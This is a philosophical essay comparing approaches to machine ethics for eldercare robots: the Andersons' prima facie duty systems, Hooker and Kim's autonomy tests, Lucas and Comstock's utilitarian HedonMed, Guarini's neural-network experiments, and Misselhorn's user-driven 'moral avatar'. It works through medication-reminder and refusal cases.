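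Hooker and Kim apply the tests to one of the Andersons' cases. A robot reminds a patient to take a medicine that would make him a little more comfortable, and he doesn't want to take it then. The Andersons say the robot should not report his refusal, because reporting it would sacrifice some of his autonomy for a small benefit. Hooker and Kim find no violation of autonomy. The patient may prefer that his supervisor not know, but that preference is not a plan, and the report does not stop him from doing anything. They also assume that reporting would produce more welfare, so their third test favors it.

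They then change the case so that a report costs the patient a privilege. In the table below, the privilege is an outing.

| The patient's plan | Robot reports only patients who have consented to reports | Robot reports every refusal |
|---|---|---|
| "If I have taken my medicine, I will go on the outing" | No interference | No interference |
| "If I have not taken it and never consented to reports, I will go on the outing" | No interference | Interference |

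A robot that requires consent acts only if the patient has consented and has not taken the medicine. These conditions can never hold at the same time as those of either plan. Without the consent requirement, the robot's conditions can hold at the same time as the second plan's, so the robot can prevent an outing the patient was entitled to take.

This is more useful than a score of –2 because a care home can learn from it how to make reporting acceptable. Hooker and Kim add that patients must understand the consequences and have realistic alternatives to consenting. A care home would also have to let patients withdraw consent. Otherwise, a form signed on admission could justify every later report.

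The conditional form also helps with reminders. Hooker and Kim describe a pedestrian who plans to cross the road when no car is coming. Pulling her out of the path of a car she has not noticed does not interfere with her plan, though pulling her back from an empty road would. Likewise, reminding a patient who means to take a pill at eight but forgets does not interfere with the patient's plan. That is a reason to score such a reminder 0 for autonomy, as the Andersons' 2017 robot did, and the reason does not depend on asking an ethicist.

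However, applying the tests still takes a good deal of judgment. Hooker and Kim's verdict on the first patient depends on what counts as interference, which they assume people know well enough. The report defeats the patient's plan if he plans to keep his medical decisions private, but not if he merely wishes for privacy.

The refusal dilemma, in which a man refuses an antibiotic on religious grounds, raises a similar difficulty. A doctor who tries again to persuade him does not prevent him from refusing, so the second test seems to allow another attempt. The third test would then require one whenever the chance of saving his life outweighed his distress. The ethicists, however, accept his refusal. Anyone who agrees with them is using an intuition to correct the formal tests.

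The Andersons' best reply appeals to expertise and revision. In the 2021 interview with Anderson and colleagues, Susan Leigh Anderson argued that ethicists who know a field have expertise that others lack, which the Andersons think comes from long reflection on ethical questions. They expect more agreement in medicine than in business partly because medicine's goal, the patient's health, is ethically defensible in itself, whereas making as much money as possible may not be.

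Anderson and Anderson treat a learned principle as provisional. They keep testing it on further cases, and an ethicist using GenEth can also withdraw a mistaken verdict.

GenEth's ability to detect contradictory verdicts answers the objection that intuitions are inconsistent better than the objection that they are biased. If all ethicists underestimate how much older people resent being reported, their verdicts will agree and GenEth will detect no problem. Agreement is better evidence when people have reached their views independently, but MedEthEx's verdicts came from one book and one project ethicist. Designers could supply some of the missing independence by applying formal tests alongside the learned rule and examining the cases where the two disagree, such as that of a patient who does not want a small discomfort reported.

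### One duty or several

In *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, Lucas and Comstock agree that a robot should begin with expert opinion but deny that it will always need several duties. Their premises are that human beings have one overriding duty, to "satisfice" expected welfare, and that artificial agents have the same duties as human beings. Satisficing means choosing an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. For Lucas and Comstock, an option is good enough if it makes some people happier without making anyone unhappy.

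Lucas and Comstock call their imagined robot HedonMed. It would give weight to autonomy because people are happier when they feel in control of their lives, and would override a patient only in the rare cases when her welfare required it. When it lacked time or information, it would follow simple rules such as "take the medicine the doctor prescribes". They take this idea from the philosopher R. M. Hare, who thought people should use ordinary moral rules in daily life and calculate consequences only when they can do it properly.

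According to the abstract of the published chapter, this theory reaches the same verdict as the Andersons' robot about when to override an elderly patient. The example is Edith, who is late taking her medicine. Lucas and Comstock score reminding her at three points in time but score leaving her alone only at the first, so the comparison needs some reconstruction.

The table below treats their scores for reminding her as amounts of happiness and counts leaving her alone as 0. Annoyance subtracts 1 from a reminder's total, and any harm the reminder prevents or benefit it brings adds to it. The last two columns apply MedEthEx's rule, with opposite scores for harm and benefit if the robot does nothing.

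| Edith's situation | Net happiness from a reminder | One duty | Three duties, if she forgot | Three duties, if she decided freely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An hour late, no danger yet | 0 – 1 = –1 | Wait | Wait | Wait |
| Considerable danger | 2 – 1 = +1 | Remind | Remind | Wait |
| Greatest danger | 4 – 1 = +3 | Remind | Remind | Wait |

If Edith has simply forgotten, the two theories agree at all three times. Any theory that counts danger in favor of a reminder and annoyance against it will switch from waiting to reminding at some point, and an alarm clock set for the right hour would also remind her on time. Edith's case therefore gives no reason to prefer one duty to three, and EthEl's success with such a case is no evidence for Ross's theory.

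The last column is more informative because it shows where the theories can disagree. If Edith understands the danger and has freely decided to skip the medicine, MedEthEx's rule lets her decision stand. HedonMed would remind her as soon as the expected gain exceeded her annoyance. The choice between the theories depends on whether a considered refusal matters apart from its effect on the patient's happiness.

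Lucas and Comstock argue that no informed, reasonable person would accept an interference with her autonomy that was not in her best interests overall. That seems right, but it doesn't follow that she would accept every interference that was in her best interests. A Jehovah's Witness may refuse a blood transfusion knowing that it would save her life. HedonMed could count her distress at being transfused as unhappiness, and let her refuse if she would suffer enough. But then a patient who would quickly get over the distress would have a weaker claim to refuse, which seems wrong.

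The Andersons recommend prima facie duties partly because these allow for "needed exceptions" to simpler theories. Lucas and Comstock object that this begs the question. A utilitarian may deny that the exceptions are needed, and the Andersons cannot refute that denial by showing that ethicists disagree with it.

Lucas and Comstock's own theory also has gaps. In one of their examples, Peter needs a medicine to survive and Paul wants it to relieve a small, tolerable pain. They think a utilitarian doctor would give it to Peter. That choice is surely correct, but Paul is left in pain, so it is not "good enough" by their definition if his pain counts as unhappiness. The theory has to permit some losses, so it needs an account of how much one patient may lose for the sake of another. Ross's separate duties of justice and nonmaleficence at least address that question.

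They also expect HedonMed to move away from expert opinion as it gathers information, though never so far that people would unplug it. A patient would then struggle to tell whether its advice was based on her welfare or only on what the public would tolerate.

Lucas and Comstock's contrast with EthEl rests partly on a misreading. They write that EthEl stops calculating when it reaches a conclusion that contradicts a prima facie duty, and they describe such duties as absolute. But whenever a patient refuses treatment, MedEthEx's rule sacrifices either some of the patient's autonomy or whatever the treatment would have achieved.

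### Whether a reason always counts the same way

Like the Andersons, Lucas and Comstock assume that some general principle gives the right answer. *Computational Neural Modeling and the Philosophy of Ethics* (2011) calls people who stress principles generalists and people who stress cases particularists. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, particularists deny that people find the right answer by applying universal principles to particular situations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* traces the view to Aristotle, who thought that moral generalizations hold only "for the most part".

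Particularists argue that a consideration can count for an action in one case and against it in another, which bears directly on the Andersons' rules. Someone's enjoyment is usually a reason to do something, but enjoyment of cruelty is not. If a resident asks a care robot to replay a video of his neighbor falling over because it makes him laugh, his pleasure makes the request worse.

The Andersons' rules cannot represent such a reversal. Each clause sets only minimum differentials, so an action that meets them will still meet them if a duty comes to favor it more. For example, trying again to persuade the cancer patient in denial has differentials of +2, +2 and –2, and it remains preferable if the benefit rises to +4.

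The video is a counterexample if the robot has a duty to maximize good and scores that duty by how much the resident enjoys himself, because the action then scores higher the more he laughs. An ethicist could repair this by scoring malicious pleasure as 0 or by adding a duty to protect the neighbor's dignity. Both repairs keep the rule, but somebody first has to recognize that the pleasure is malicious. The rule doesn't help with that, and particularists would say that the moral judgment happens in this recognition.

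Promises raise a similar problem. A patient might falsely tell a robot that her doctor has canceled her pills, and the robot might promise not to mention them to the nurse. A promise obtained by deception may give the robot no reason to keep quiet. If so, making the promise more solemn would not create a reason, but a designer who scores commitments by their seriousness would still give it a higher value.

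The assumption is safer in the refusal dilemma, because it is hard to think of a patient for whom greater danger alone would make a second conversation less appropriate. A dying man may find the subject more distressing the sicker he is, but a scorer can count that distress as a harm of trying again. Ethicists can check for reversals when there are three duties and one kind of decision, and they will probably find few, but they would have many more cases to check for a robot with seven duties and different tasks throughout the day.

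Jonathan Dancy, a particularist, had suggested that neural networks might show how people can learn right from wrong without moral rules. To test this idea, the philosopher Guarini trained a small network on 59 cases and tried it on 267 more. In each case, Jack or Jill kills the other or lets the other die, with some motive or consequence. The network received only the cases and, during training, the verdict "permissible" or "impermissible" for each, with no moral rules.

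Guarini's network nevertheless behaved as if each feature always counted in favor of an act or always counted against it. It classified killing as impermissible when given no other information about the act. When Guarini replaced the verb with a meaningless blank and added that Jill gained freedom from a burden that someone had imposed on her, the network answered "permissible". It classified all 37 cases in which Jack or Jill killed to gain that freedom as impermissible, and all 37 in which one let the other die to gain it as permissible. Guarini's explanation is that gaining this freedom counts in favor of the act each time but does not outweigh killing.

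Guarini calls this kind of principle a contributory standard. The strength of a feature can vary with the circumstances, but it counts in a fixed direction provided that certain background conditions hold. Planning, for example, may make a bank robber's killing worse but make killing in a just war less bad by keeping it under control. The Andersons' minimum differentials require each feature to count in a fixed direction.

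The experiment supports them only a little, because the network learned from verdicts someone had chosen for a narrow range of cases. A network trained on cases of malicious pleasure might well learn that pleasure can count for or against an action.

Guarini also gives an argument that does not depend on the network. A man is stuck in the only exit from a cave, and the people behind him can save themselves only by killing him. In a second version they have to wound him gravely, and in a third they only have to ask him to move. Killing him resembles wounding him far more than it resembles asking him to move. That makes sense if killing him is still wrong in one respect, even when saving the others justifies it. If the good outcome canceled the wrong, the first and third cases would be much more alike.

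In earlier work with such networks, Guarini concluded that particularists may underestimate the need for principles when people revise their judgments. For example, a doctor might accept a refusal from a man who is afraid of needles but keep pressing a woman who refuses an injection for the same reason. If nothing else differs, one of the decisions must change. To see this, the doctor needs the principle that a patient's sex is not a reason to take a refusal less seriously, whereas a system that only classifies cases could keep reproducing both decisions.

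Guarini suggests that people may classify cases quickly, without stating any standard, and then use explicit standards to reason about the results and correct them. This idea is a better defense of the Andersons' method than the claim that their rules are complete. Even if no finite rule covers every case, a written rule gives ethicists something specific to criticize, and GenEth's search for contradictions shows them pairs like the man and the woman.

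### Whose values the robot should follow

The philosopher Catrin Misselhorn accepts that care robots need some moral framework but objects to letting ethicists decide how to weigh the values in it. It is not clear what makes someone an expert in ethics, or why an expert's verdict should bind anybody else. Misselhorn appeals to the view that moral decisions must be justifiable to the people they affect. The most direct way to meet this requirement is to ask those people what matters to them.

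Misselhorn (2024), in *Machine Ethics in Care*, strengthens the argument with Rawls's later work. Rawls thought that careful, reasonable people will go on disagreeing about moral questions because the evidence is complex, moral concepts are vague, and people's whole experience of life shapes how they weigh considerations. Misselhorn concludes that people have a moral right to make their own moral decisions, and that this right is especially strong when the decision mainly affects them. Experts who decide how robots should treat older people without involving those people are being paternalistic.

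Susan Leigh Anderson has accepted that public opinion can play a role in decisions about new technologies such as driverless cars. In Misselhorn's view, following public opinion would not solve the problem in eldercare. If four out of five residents want a robot to report every fall, a majority vote would still impose the reports on the fifth.

One objection is that people can want too little for themselves. Some older people feel useless and believe they don't deserve good care, and a robot that simply followed their wishes would confirm that belief. Misselhorn would discuss such attitudes with older people in interviews and focus groups, which ethicists could join, rather than let experts overrule them. She also starts from Martha Nussbaum and Amartya Sen's capabilities approach, which lists things people need to live well and are morally entitled to, such as health, bodily integrity and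 the chance to form their own idea of a good life.

Her plan for a robot has four steps:

1. Researchers interview older people to find out which values matter to them in care.
2. They write everyday scenarios in which those values conflict. For example, should the robot constantly send medical data to a hospital, which may protect the user's health but reduces privacy?
3. Programmers translate the scenarios into a form the robot can use.
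4. Each user chooses between options in the scenarios. The robot infers how the user ranks the values, applies the ranking to new situations and keeps adjusting it.

A robot should be able to learn a user's ranking of values quickly, but it would also have to learn how much of one value the user will give up for another. Three values have six possible orders, which three yes-or-no questions can distinguish. Seven values have 5,040 orders, which require at least 13 questions. Learning the trade-offs could take far more questions than a tired elderly user wants to answer. For example, a user who ranks health above privacy may still refuse to have a camera in the bedroom if the health benefit is tiny.

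In 2024, Misselhorn described the finished system as a "moral avatar", an extension of the user's moral character. The user should be able to override any of its decisions. It should learn the user's values by asking, because learning them by watching might violate privacy that the user values. Misselhorn thinks such a robot could protect the user's autonomy better than some relatives, who may be tempted to impose their own views.

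Misselhorn considers the objection that people give up some of their autonomy when they hand moral decisions to a machine. She replies that the avatar decides only when its user cannot. Remote control would leave every decision with the user, but someone who is about to forget a pill cannot direct a robot to remind her. Some critics think that emphasizing independence overlooks how much everyone in care depends on others. Misselhorn answers that it is patronizing to tell older people that their wish for independence is a mistake.

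The Andersons could reply that respect for autonomy is already one of their duties. This is a strong answer for MedEthEx, where a fully autonomous refusal always prevails, so a patient's religious convictions can override the doctor's view of what is good for him. In their verdicts, the ethicists protect the patient's right to reject their other values.

This answer is much weaker for EthEl. For example, two patients might miss the same pill, which prevents a mild swelling. Anna wants her nurse to know about every missed dose, and Bert wants a report only if his life is in danger. EthEl has the same five entries for both, so it must treat them alike. The duty of autonomy could distinguish them if someone asked both patients and scored a report as respecting Anna's wishes and violating Bert's, but EthEl has no way to receive this information.

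Even if the autonomy score were well informed, the doctor would still score the other duties. A doctor may give a strong painkiller the highest score for benefit, while the patient would accept some pain to be alert when her grandchildren visit. MedEthEx's rule upholds her refusal if it is fully autonomous. But she has to refuse each time, and until she does, the program uses the doctor's view of her welfare in place of her own. A robot that had learned her priorities would not urge her to take the drug on visiting days.

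Misselhorn's proposal still leaves a role for experts, because somebody must choose the list of capabilities, write the scenarios and decide when an older person's modest wishes reflect low self-esteem. The framework must also limit what users can ask for, since she doesn't want a robot to help someone hurt or insult other people. She restricts the avatar to people who live at home, are physically frail and can still make basic decisions about their lives. This excludes most of the care homes where researchers have studied robots.

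The refusal dilemma takes a new form when a robot acts as an avatar of its user's values. Suppose that Bert has told his avatar that he values his health above almost everything. A month later he hears a false rumor about his heart medicine, stops taking it and orders the robot not to tell anyone. If the robot obeys, his mistake leads it to abandon the values he taught it. If it reports him, it puts his earlier answers above his present decision. Misselhorn's rule that the user can always override the robot favors obedience. Under MedEthEx's rule, the doctor would talk to him again, because his decision rests on a misunderstanding and his health is at risk. Before obeying, the avatar could likewise ask him why he has changed his mind.
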